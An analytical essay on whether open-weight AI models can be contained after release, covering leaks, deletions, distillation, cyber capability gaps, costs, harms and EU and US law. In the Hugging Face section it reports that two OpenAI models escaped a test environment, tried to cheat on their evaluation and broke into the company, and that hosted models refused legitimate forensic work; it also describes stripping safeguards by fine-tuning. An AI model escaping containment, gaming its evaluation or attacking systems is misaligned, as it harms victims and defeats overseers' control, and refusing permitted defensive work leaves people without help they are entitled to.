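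WizardLM-2 came from a famous company, and enthusiasts were waiting for it. Deletion has worked somewhat better for obscure models. In May 2025, the image-model hub Civitai banned models made to depict real people, which users had often used to make sexual images without consent, and deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how a reporter got a list of the deleted models from two University of Zurich researchers and found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, where volunteers had uploaded them again under meaningless names. In December, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that such material was still easy to find there.

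At least a tenth of the deleted models therefore survived. The true share is probably higher, since the reporter checked only one hub and people may have kept private copies. But some models seem to have been lost. Civitai cut off access to many sooner than the volunteers expected, and one volunteer spoke of "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up", according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

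A model is more likely to remain available after a ban if many people have downloaded it. Suppose that one downloader in a thousand keeps the file and is willing to share it after the ban. If 100 people have downloaded the model, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will share it. If 10,000 people have, that chance is less than one in 20,000. Volunteers who try to save every model improve the odds for unpopular ones, because they copy models that hardly anyone else wanted. Advance notice helps these volunteers, and Civitai had given some.

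More recent figures also show that many deleted models remain available. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 image models from eight hubs, with data up to May 2026. Their makers advertised uses that the hubs' rules forbid or restrict, mostly sexual images and copyrighted characters. An archive site listed 8,318 of the models, including 997 (12%) that Civitai had removed but anyone could still get through the archive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) gives a much higher figure for explicit models that users of the forum 4chan recommended to each other. Of those they shared through an archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once and were still available.

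The two figures differ partly because people are more likely to link to an archive when the original page is gone. Neither figure is a survival rate, because both studies left out models that vanished completely. The 4chan study included only links that still worked, so a model that nobody had saved could not appear in its data.

### How restricted models get out

A developer that wants to avoid this problem can give the weights only to people it approves. Meta tried this with LLaMA, the first of its Llama models. On February 24, 2023, it offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody on 4chan posted a link to all four models, which had between 7 and 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. At 16 bits per parameter, they would take up about 236 GB in total. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people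 download pieces of a file from each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

Users soon put the models on ordinary websites too, and Meta filed takedown requests. GitHub (2023) published one dated March 20, which it applied to a project and 402 copies. Meta could therefore remove hundreds of copies from a large site that complies with the law by sending one request, but by then the files had been circulating for more than two weeks. Its approval process had kept the weights from the public for only a week. A release to five laboratories would probably stay secret for longer, especially if each laboratory received a differently marked file and knew that a leak could be traced to it.

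A thief can also take weights that the developer never meant to share, and the developer may not notice. Very large files are somewhat easier to guard. A file the size of Kimi K3's would take about 35 hours to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, so limiting outgoing data could give a developer time to react. Theft doesn't always lead to wide copying. A government that stole a rival's best model would have good reason to keep it to itself. The public can't easily tell how often thefts succeed, since neither the thief nor the victim gains much by announcing one.

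### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation doesn't require access to the model's file. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 false accounts. In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had made another 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and given totals for five of them.

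| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

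The June and September totals for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Some exchanges may not have become training data, because Moonshot AI and DeepSeek also passed some of Claude's answers to their own customers. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting campaigns, which would make the growth since February look larger than it was. Even so, the totals are very large for a service that doesn't allow customers in China.

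Anthropic's countermeasures had some effect. Anthropic reports no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Z.ai's researchers tried to collect Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Strict controls on one model therefore seem to protect that model while pushing copying to other models. But when Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another group.

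Uren doubts that the US government can do much better. The resellers who supply Chinese AI companies with access also serve students, professors and programmers in China, at prices as much as 70–90% below the official ones. As a sideline, the resellers sell records of these customers' conversations to AI companies. To stop distillation, a government would therefore have to shut down a profitable market that exists mainly for other reasons. Uren thinks the June order that took Fable 5 offline probably would have worked, but only because it cut off everyone else too.

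It is also unclear how much of Chinese models' performance distillation explains. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in July 2026 that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, didn't think it could explain how good Kimi K3 was, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). OpenAI has itself complained about distillation, so Ball had little reason to play it down.

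If Ball is right, Moonshot AI did much of the work independently, and better protection of American models would not have prevented Kimi K3. A company that develops an equivalent model doesn't need anyone else's file, and starting later reduces the computation it needs. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold in a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a rival six months behind needs only about 40% as much. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites AI founders who say China is roughly two years behind in computing power. The advantage of starting later may help explain why Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind. Distillation and rented or smuggled chips may explain some of the rest.

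### How far behind are open-weight models?

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated how long it takes for an ability that first appeared in a hosted model to become available in a model anyone can download. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on cyberattacks, matched each with the earlier closed model that performed about as well, and counted the months between their release dates.

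One part of the test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

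In the other part, each model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines by itself. A complete attack took 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran most of the models ten times and compared the average number of steps they completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models even then.

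The estimate of four to seven months therefore describes the best open-weight model on two kinds of test, and isn't a margin of error. Weaker open-weight models can be further behind. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than short tasks, and nobody was defending the simulated company. The gap was six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it has narrowed. The open models were also cheaper to use. A full-length attack on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

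AISI warns that the gap may change. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made unusually large gains, and the July test could not show how quickly open models would catch up. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3's weights less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared, so this result is compatible with a gap of four to seven months, but it suggests that a sudden advance in closed models can widen the gap for a while.

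### The case for making copies inconvenient

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a general ban on open-weight models would be a terrible idea, but proposes that governments test all highly capable models and ban the ones that fail. Such a ban wouldn't need to be perfect. Governments also outlaw guns, copyright infringement and images of child sexual abuse, and few people would call those laws pointless because some people break them.

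The argument then depends on where people get models. Most people download weights from a hub such as Hugging Face or use a large model on servers owned by companies like Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The US can regulate all of these companies. After a ban, anyone who still wanted the model would have to look for it on illegal marketplaces, like those that sell stolen credit cards. An ordinary company wouldn't build a product on it, and a curious teenager might not find it.

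Several findings about harmful image models support this argument. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 archived files to just 424 accounts on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face could remove them all, though their owners could upload them elsewhere. Two commercial services let customers use 3,930 of the harmful models online without downloading anything. Some makers also take payment for new models, and one group advertised 914 completed orders. All of this business depends on companies with addresses and bank accounts. Civitai changed its rules partly under pressure from payment companies.

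Most users of the largest language models depend even more on such companies, so banning a model like Kimi K3 could stop most people from using it, even if many had kept the file. Banning a model that runs on a laptop would have much less effect.

Amodei objects instead that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop hackers or terrorists, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". His opposition is fairly credible, since Anthropic would gain from having fewer competitors under such a ban. But his objection applies mainly to rules about who may use a model. MacCarthy's ban would also apply to hubs and cloud companies, which criminals use too.

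Foreign hosting is a more serious difficulty, and MacCarthy concedes that US law can't easily reach hosts, developers and customers abroad. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, and China has its own large hub, ModelScope. If the US government ordered Hugging Face to delete Kimi K3, an attacker in another country could still download it from a Chinese site and rent a server in China. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that a US ban on open-weight models would leave the rest of the world relying on Chinese ones, which might have weaker safeguards. MacCarthy proposes an agreement with China on a few dangers that threaten both countries, with access to the American market as an incentive.

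That is somewhat plausible, because the Chinese government has its own doubts about unlimited release. Cheung and Wang describe it as moving towards a system in which companies could freely publish basic models, would need a security review for the most advanced ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. Such a policy could prevent the public release of many new models, which would be far more effective than deleting them from American websites. It would not affect the copies of Qwen, GLM and Kimi that people already have.

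### The precedent of encryption software

An Atlantic Council commentary compares the calls for a ban on open-weight models with Washington's campaign against strong encryption in the 1990s. At the time, the US government treated strong encryption programs as weapons, and companies needed a licence to export them. In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover books. In 2000, the government gave up most of the controls.

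The policy failed if its aim was to keep strong encryption from every foreign government and criminal, but it had a large effect on ordinary users. For several years, American companies such as Netscape supplied foreign customers with web browsers that used 40-bit keys, while Americans could get 128-bit ones. A 40-bit key has only about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a student in France found one in about eight days by trying possible values on borrowed computers. Most people used whatever their browser came with, although anyone could have looked for something better. The policy also did lasting harm. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys, which attackers could exploit.

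Controls on a leading AI model are in some ways more likely to work than controls on PGP were. PGP was small enough to print and ran on any personal computer, and a good programmer could write a similar program from published mathematics. Kimi K3's weights would fill roughly 500 million printed pages, and building an equivalent model takes a great deal of money and computing power. Few companies have both, so a government knows whom to regulate. But these advantages disappear as the same abilities become available in smaller models. A language model that fits on a memory stick and runs on a laptop is about as hard to control as PGP was.

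### Stopping copies, delaying them or reducing casual use

Whether restriction works depends on its aim. A government that wants no copies at all has to act before publication, when the developer can still refuse to release the weights. Even then it has to prevent theft, and it can't stop a foreign company from developing an equivalent. The cases of LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Civitai strongly suggest that once many people have downloaded a model, it can't be completely removed.

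Delaying copying is more realistic, though again mostly before publication. LLaMA's approval process delayed it by one week, and Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 barely delayed it at all. By contrast, models that leading American developers keep private have recently been four to seven months ahead of open-weight models in their ability to carry out cyberattacks. That delay lasts only until the developer publishes its weights or a rival publishes an equally capable model, so one cautious company can't extend it alone. The value of a few extra months depends on how people use them, which matters when deciding whether to release a model.

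It is harder to tell whether restrictions reduce casual use. The most careful test concerns sexual deepfakes rather than models. In April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a bill against publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, closed after losing an essential service provider. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used trends in other kinds of pornography on three other sites to estimate how much deepfake activity each would have had without the two events. Actual activity was at or above the estimate on all three.

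This is evidence that people moved elsewhere and that closing one site is not enough. It is weaker evidence that total activity didn't fall, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro didn't subtract the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed. Activity on one of the three sites had also begun to rise before the closure. They found no sign that the sites were removing images, so the study tested a closure and a threat of enforcement, but not actual enforcement on every site.

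Civitai's experience is similarly ambiguous. It tightened its rules on April 23, 2025, and the next day the archive site added a large number of Civitai's models. Wang and colleagues counted 451 new harmful models on Civitai itself in April and 446 in May, so the stricter rules hardly discouraged people from uploading them. The later deletion of 50,000 models had a clearer effect, since many of them seem to be gone. But the number of available models is a poor measure of use, because people may make as many images as before if ten popular models remain.

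The argument that a ban would reduce casual use is stronger for large language models than for small models, because people would need expensive hardware as well as a file that is hard to find. For small models, the effect depends largely on how many people would install one themselves if they could no longer use a convenient website. The two commercial services that offer harmful image models don't publish usage figures, so outsiders can't tell how many customers a ban would affect.

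## What is gained and what is lost when anyone may copy a model?

A ban that made copies of a model hard to find would take them away from researchers and hospitals as well as criminals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people do with copies, and the evidence on both benefits and harms is patchy. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic benefit of open-weight models, so they relied on research into related subjects, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. That estimate may not apply to open-weight models, because programmers can read and repair ordinary software line by line but can't do the same with weights.

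### Research and neglected languages

Some research, such as the tests that compare two models' weights, is impossible through a chat window. To study how a model represents an idea, a researcher has to read the numbers inside it while it works. Tse and colleagues also mention that outsiders with a copy can check a developer's claims and repeat each other's experiments. A downloaded copy stays the same for years, whereas a provider may change or withdraw a hosted model halfway through a study.

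Tse and colleagues argue for these benefits but do not measure them. Developers could keep part of the benefit without publishing weights if they gave access to approved laboratories, as Meta first did with LLaMA. This would be less helpful to students unknown to the developers.

A developer may see no profit in serving the speakers of a small language, but a university that has the weights can itself fine-tune the model on texts in that language. South Korean developers publish many derivatives of foreign models, so people do adapt them. This is weak evidence that small languages benefit, because Korean is not a neglected language and a published derivative may have no users. Some providers also let customers fine-tune hosted models without a copy of the weights, but only for languages the provider is willing to support.

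### Lower prices

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) combined test scores with prices and usage on OpenRouter, which they estimate handles just under 1% of the market for API access to models. Closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average, yet they accounted for about 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue. Closed models scored about 10% higher when new, but open models caught up within three to six months.

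Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on the tests. Switching would have saved OpenRouter's customers $104–146 million in 2025. Scaling this up to the whole market, they estimate a saving of $24.8 billion by their preferred method, or about 70% of all spending. Other methods give between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

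The customers didn't switch, so that figure doesn't measure a benefit they got from open models. Some of them probably had good reasons that test scores don't capture, such as reliability or the cost of rebuilding their software around another model. To estimate what people actually saved, Nagle and Yue calculated how much more the users of open models would have paid for closed ones. The result was between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year, at most a twentieth of the unrealised saving. This estimate leaves out fine-tuned models and everything people run on their own machines, and it doesn't account for how much more closed models would have cost without open competitors.

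Since then, many customers seem to have switched. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives estimates of OpenRouter's weekly traffic, with closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI counted separately.

| Week beginning | All tokens | Closed models from the four US companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
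| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The other 77% in July includes closed models from other companies, so the share of open models was smaller. Even so, actual savings in 2026 were probably well above those of 2025. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Use of the four American companies' closed models also grew nearly fortyfold over the eighteen months, so open models mostly took a share of new demand.

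Publishing weights lowers prices because any company with enough chips can then offer the model, and competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. *The Price of Progress* finds that open models offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models had the highest accuracy. The paper suggests that competition caused a large fall in prices, but it doesn't isolate the effect of competition. Open models aren't always cheap. According to Taboga, running a standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, which is 57% less than with Claude Fable 5 but more than three times as much as with GLM-5.2, another open-weight model.

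People who run their own copy pay for chips, engineers and maintenance instead of API fees. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026), a paper on finding software flaws, points out that a cheap model can raise the total cost if it reports more false flaws, because somebody has to check each one.

### Private use, and the Hugging Face break-in

A hospital with its own copy of a model can use it on patients' records without sending them to another company. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on treatment decisions for cancer patients and provides some evidence that the hospital needn't accept worse answers. Of the three models that offered the best performance for their cost, two were open-weight. Open-weight models also made serious errors less often, at rates of 4.2–7.7% compared with about 21% for the more aggressive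 closed models, though their caution made them less decisive. But the researchers used the models through APIs, so the results don't show whether a hospital could run one safely on its own machines.

The best-documented case of private use is the investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got into part of the company's systems and spread over a weekend, reaching some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort alerts, detected the intrusion. The security team then had to work out from a long log what the agent had done.

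The team first sent the log to hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines, and within hours it had reconstructed the timeline and listed the credentials the intruder had touched. The company says such work usually takes days. During this analysis, the log, which referred to stolen credentials, stayed inside the company.

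This account comes from Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, but it is believable because Anthropic itself says that Fable 5's safeguards block many legitimate requests. Hugging Face's conclusion was also fairly restrained: it wrote that the case was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Others went further. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that the safeguards had "impaired defensive security" and that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks Chinese ones would do.

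A different hosted model might have worked. Anthropic already gave selected organisations access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and a provider could approve a company like Hugging Face before an emergency. That would have solved the refusals, but the team would still have had to send a log full of stolen credentials to another company. Advance approval also wouldn't help a small firm that nobody thought to approve. A copy can therefore be useful in an emergency, but one case isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

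### Independence from providers and governments

In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could keep using it. *Model Panic*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi won't commit to a technology that Washington can switch off.

Nobody has quantified this benefit, which works like insurance. In June it was probably small for most customers, who had barely started using Fable 5 and could go back to Anthropic's older models. It would be much larger for a country that lost access to all American hosted models at once.

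A copy doesn't make its owner fully independent. Running a large model takes advanced chips, which the United States also controls, and the owner has no right to the next version. If Beijing restricts foreign access to China's most advanced models, which R Street itself considers possible, people who already have GLM-5.2 will keep it, but it will gradually fall behind newer models.

### Sexual images made without consent

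If an offender could have used a hosted model just as easily as a copied one, keeping the weights secret would have done little to prevent the harm. The evidence that copying makes a difference is strongest for sexual images of children, because offenders have discussed the alternatives among themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that downloadable models are still their "tool of choice". On some forums, offenders warn each other that the provider of a hosted model could identify them, and some forums ban users who try hosted models.

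Some of this harm also lasts longer because the files can be copied. Offenders have used pictures of an abuse survivor, now in her twenties, to make add-on models, which they have offered for free.

Internet Watch Foundation analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the number of reports containing such material rose from 193 to 491, and the number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a total of 15,036 images and videos for the two years together, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. The total therefore rose by only about 15%, and the number of still images fell by roughly a third. Much of the increase in videos seems to be a shift from still images to video, which is also the analysts' impression. The shift still made the material worse, since 65% of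 the AI videos were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

The foundation says the release of several open-weight video models in 2025 may have contributed to the change, but it doesn't claim to have shown this. AI-generated material is still a small part of the child abuse material it handles.

Hosted services cause similar harm. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudifying" apps, and 11 boys were identified as having made or shared the pictures. Such an app may run on an open-weight model, so copying may have contributed indirectly, but its customers don't need their own copy of the model. There is no count like the foundation's for images of adults, only indirect signs such as the tens of thousands of add-on models on public websites. A hosted service could block illegal requests, as Mai and colleagues note, but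 one that makes its money from such images has little reason to. Keeping weights secret would therefore help only if the authorities also acted against these services.

### Cyberattacks

Attackers have more alternatives. The British warning in November named both cheap open models and resold access to hosted ones. Outsiders know most about the attacks in Anthropic's reports. Those attacks all involved a hosted model, as expected, since Anthropic can see only attacks that use its own models.

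The victim of an attack by an AI agent may be unable to tell what kind of model was behind it. When Hugging Face published its account of the break-in, it had analysed the intruder's actions in detail but still didn't know whether the agent ran on a hosted model or an open-weight one. *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026) explains that two OpenAI models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment and were trying to cheat on their own evaluation. The attack therefore came from models that OpenAI ran itself, while an open-weight model helped the defenders. If the attacker had been a person with a private copy of GLM-5.2, no developer could have told Hugging Face which model was used.

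R Street reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safeguards, which is evidence of interest but not of an attack. It also reports that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, used older open-weight models to find software flaws, with results comparable to those of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. R Street concludes that restricting a model doesn't keep others from gaining the same ability. That may be too strong, because the firms searched the same software in which Mythos had already found flaws, so they knew there was something to find.

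A hosted model would probably serve many attackers about as well as a copy, at least until the provider noticed them. An attacker with a copy can't be cut off in the middle of an attack and doesn't have to keep buying stolen keys. Nobody knows how many attacks this makes possible.

### Biological weapons

Research on biological weapons has measured what models can do rather than what people have done with them. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They acted as a skilled adversary with a computing budget of millions of dollars, and trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cyberattacks. They compared the results with a version of OpenAI's hosted model o3 that didn't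 refuse requests, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

The modified gpt-oss model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than a DeepSeek model that could search the web. It was much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was also weaker than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already judged that o3 could not give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models, and OpenAI released it.

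The researchers didn't give the other open-weight models the same extra training, so those models can probably do better than their scores show, and gpt-oss added less to what was already available than the comparison suggests. On the other hand, making a weapon takes more than good answers to test questions. Nobody in the study worked in a laboratory, so it can't show whether a person with the model would succeed where a person with a search engine would fail.

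The result is also over a year old, and much stronger models have since become available for download. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Developers more commonly report how often the published version refuses requests. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests. That figure helps predict what a casual user will get, but it is a poor guide to what a determined expert could do, since Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without making the model less capable.

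A hosted model might help a would-be poisoner as much as a copied one, depending on how good its safeguards are. Someone who gets past them has a stronger model, but the provider may be watching. Copying therefore adds the most danger when open models are nearly as capable as hosted ones and the hosted ones are well guarded. Both conditions are closer to being true now than in 2025.

### Flaws that stay in the copies

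According to Taboga, Moonshot AI has acknowledged that Kimi K3 can act too readily when instructions are ambiguous and make decisions the user didn't expect. The company can correct its hosted version, but other people's copies will keep the flaw until their owners replace them. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications depend on a few open models, one flaw can cause failures in all those applications. They add that fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, even when the new training data are harmless.

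This harm does come from copying, but its size is unknown. Newer versions of the models found most often in internet scans have long been available, so many owners evidently don't update. The scans can't measure how many of them were harmed as a result. Keeping an old version also has an advantage, since a developer can't make it worse. Nobody with a downloaded model would have received a faulty update like the one OpenAI had to withdraw from GPT-4o.

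### Untracked use hides both harm and benefit

Because private copies leave so few records, the known cases are a biased sample. Suppose that criminals carry out 1,000 attacks with hosted models and 1,000 with private copies. Providers find 300 of the first group in their logs, while investigators trace 20 of the second to a copied model. The public record will contain fifteen times as many attacks with hosted models, although the true numbers are equal. A government that relied on this record would greatly underestimate the risk from copies.

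The benefits of copying can also go unrecorded in the same way. If a clinic uses an open-weight model through OpenRouter, the tokens it uses appear in Nagle and Yue's data. If it runs the same model on its own computer, they don't, and Nagle and Yue say it is nearly impossible to measure all use of open models. The people who most need a private copy, such as lawyers with confidential files or villagers without reliable internet, are the least likely to be counted.

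There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out. Benefits may be undercounted more than harms, because a crime usually has a victim who may complain, whereas an accountant whose local model drafts good letters has no reason to tell anyone. But criminals hide what they do, while companies like to announce their savings, which may make the uncounted harm larger. The Internet Watch Foundation is sure its own count is too low, because offenders exchange models and images through encrypted networks it can't see.

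A lack of reported misuse is better evidence of safety for some harms than for others. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and that this was no evidence of safety. That is slightly too strict, because people would notice an epidemic even if they never learned which model had helped cause it. The lack of one is therefore good evidence that past models didn't lead to one. It is much weaker evidence about the next model, which may be able to do things earlier ones could not. For fraud or harassment, a lack of reports is even weaker evidence, since victims seldom know that the perpetrator used AI.

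*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments use simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other technologies as well as observed harms. It also proposes a system for reporting harmful incidents after a model's release. This would improve the count of harms that have a known victim, but it wouldn't record benefits, so policy based on it alone would lean towards restriction. To measure benefits, researchers could ask a random sample of hospitals, firms and universities whether they run models on their own machines, and what they would do if they couldn't. This survey would cover offline use without tracking anybody, but it wouldn't work for harm, because criminals are unlikely to answer honestly.

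## What do laws require when a model can be copied?

Even if a government can't count private copies of a model, it can usually find the company that published it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have placed most of that company's duties before release, because it has full control of the file until then. Duties after release are harder to write because the developer can't see the copies or take them back. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues judged that existing frameworks weren't equipped for the risks of open-weight models, but several new rules have taken effect since.

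### Duties before publication

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, a company that offers a new one in the EU has had to write technical documentation for the authorities, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers of open models from the first two duties, since anyone can examine a published model. They must still meet the other two because a model's weights reveal little about its training data.

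To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Guidelines from the European Commission exclude licences that forbid commercial use or make large customers negotiate separately. In a November report on Chinese AI models, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) mentions new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separately. A model released under such a licence would not qualify for the exemption, even though its weights are open.

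The exemption also ends if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate models that took fewer. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds and protect the model against theft. Developers can show that they comply by following the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, under which safeguards should withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. This is a demanding standard for an open model, since OpenAI's own researchers reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero.

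California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶ calculations. Under the law, making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment, so a developer that publishes weights has the same duties as one that opens a hosted service. Before deployment, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their risk assessments and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027. Neither state requires developers to get permission before publishing weights.

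Whether an open model reaches these thresholds depends on its design. A common approximation is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Kimi K3 uses about 50 billion parameters for each token. Such a model would pass the European threshold if trained on about 33 trillion tokens, but would need about 330 trillion to pass the Californian one. For comparison, Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion. Later stages of training add to the total, but probably not enough to close a tenfold gap. California's rules may therefore not cover a model as large as Kimi K3, even if its developer earns enough to count as a large developer. Because developers need less computation each year to reach the same ability, fixed thresholds will exclude increasingly capable models.

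The European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act proposed in November 2025, chiefly postpones duties for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. The proposal kept the exemption for open models, which does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Duties after publication

Under the AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The Code of Practice suggests that developers find out about these incidents by logging the model's inputs and outputs in a way that protects privacy, collecting complaints from users, paying people who report flaws, or watching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of use. A developer doesn't have to use every method. Logging works only on the developer's own servers, so a company that publishes its weights has to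 rely on the other methods, which give it little more information than an outsider could collect.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are short. The Code gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and up to fifteen for some other harms, starting when they learn that their model was involved. California allows fifteen days after the developer discovers an incident, or one day if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours.

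Some security duties end when a developer publishes a model's weights. Companies that sign the Code promise to protect the weights from theft until they delete them or release them for download. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. Guarding a file that anyone may download would be pointless, but a developer loses little by publishing and no longer has to pay to protect the weights.

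The AI Act's provision on recalls is less realistic. It lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission has been able to enforce such requests since August 2026. A developer that hosts the model can comply within hours, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but no developer can recall a file that other people have downloaded.

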